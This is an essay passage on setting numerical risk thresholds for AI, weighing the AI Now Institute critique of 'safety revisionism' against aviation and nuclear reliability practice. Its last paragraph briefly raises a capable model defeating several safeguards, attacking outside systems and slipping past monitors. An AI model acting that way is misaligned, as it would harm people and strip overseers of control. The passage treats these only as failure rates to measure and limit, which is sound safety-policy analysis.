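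In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute criticise this whole approach. They argue that the first risk analyses for nuclear systems, during the Cold War, led to thresholds that society came to accept and that safety-critical and defence systems must still meet. No government or international body has agreed on equivalent thresholds for AI. In their account, AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own tolerances instead, influenced by talk of an arms race and by speculative existential risks. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" because it replaces established methods and terms with vaguer ones. They argue that it lowers the standard for models in military use and lets unelected people decide how much risk to human life is acceptable. They want such models to meet the thresholds that already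 apply to the systems they become part of.

This argument is persuasive for a model that takes over an existing safety function. The reliability target for a reactor protection system or a flight control does not depend on the technology used, and EASA takes the same position. The buyer of such a model needs its failure rate, which a developer who described the risk only as "low" would not have provided.

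Developers have a stronger case for avoiding numerical limits on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, because neither has a failure history from which to derive a number. A valve manufacturer can count stuck valves, but nobody can count past cases of a model escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. Misuse also depends on how many people attempt it and how they adapt to safeguards, so its rate may change as soon as someone publishes it. A figure such as 10⁻⁶ per year could make a guess look precise, while a word like "low" would not.

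Nobody has set a limit on how often language models may fail catastrophically, and developers' inability to demonstrate a failure rate doesn't explain why. Regulators derived aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from an accident rate they were willing to accept. Governments could likewise decide what yearly chance of a catastrophe from AI they would tolerate, even before anyone knows how to show that a model meets that limit. If nobody could show that a system met it, governments would have to choose between forbidding the system and openly accepting an unproven risk.

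The next step would be harder to copy from aviation, where engineers can break a crash down into failures of parts whose rates they know. There is no agreed list of the failures that would lead to a loss of control over a language model, and a capable model might defeat several safeguards for the same reason. Developers can still measure some of these failures, such as how often a model attacks an outside system when it has the chance, or how often a monitor misses the attack. They could publish limits for those rates now, even without a figure for loss of control as a whole.
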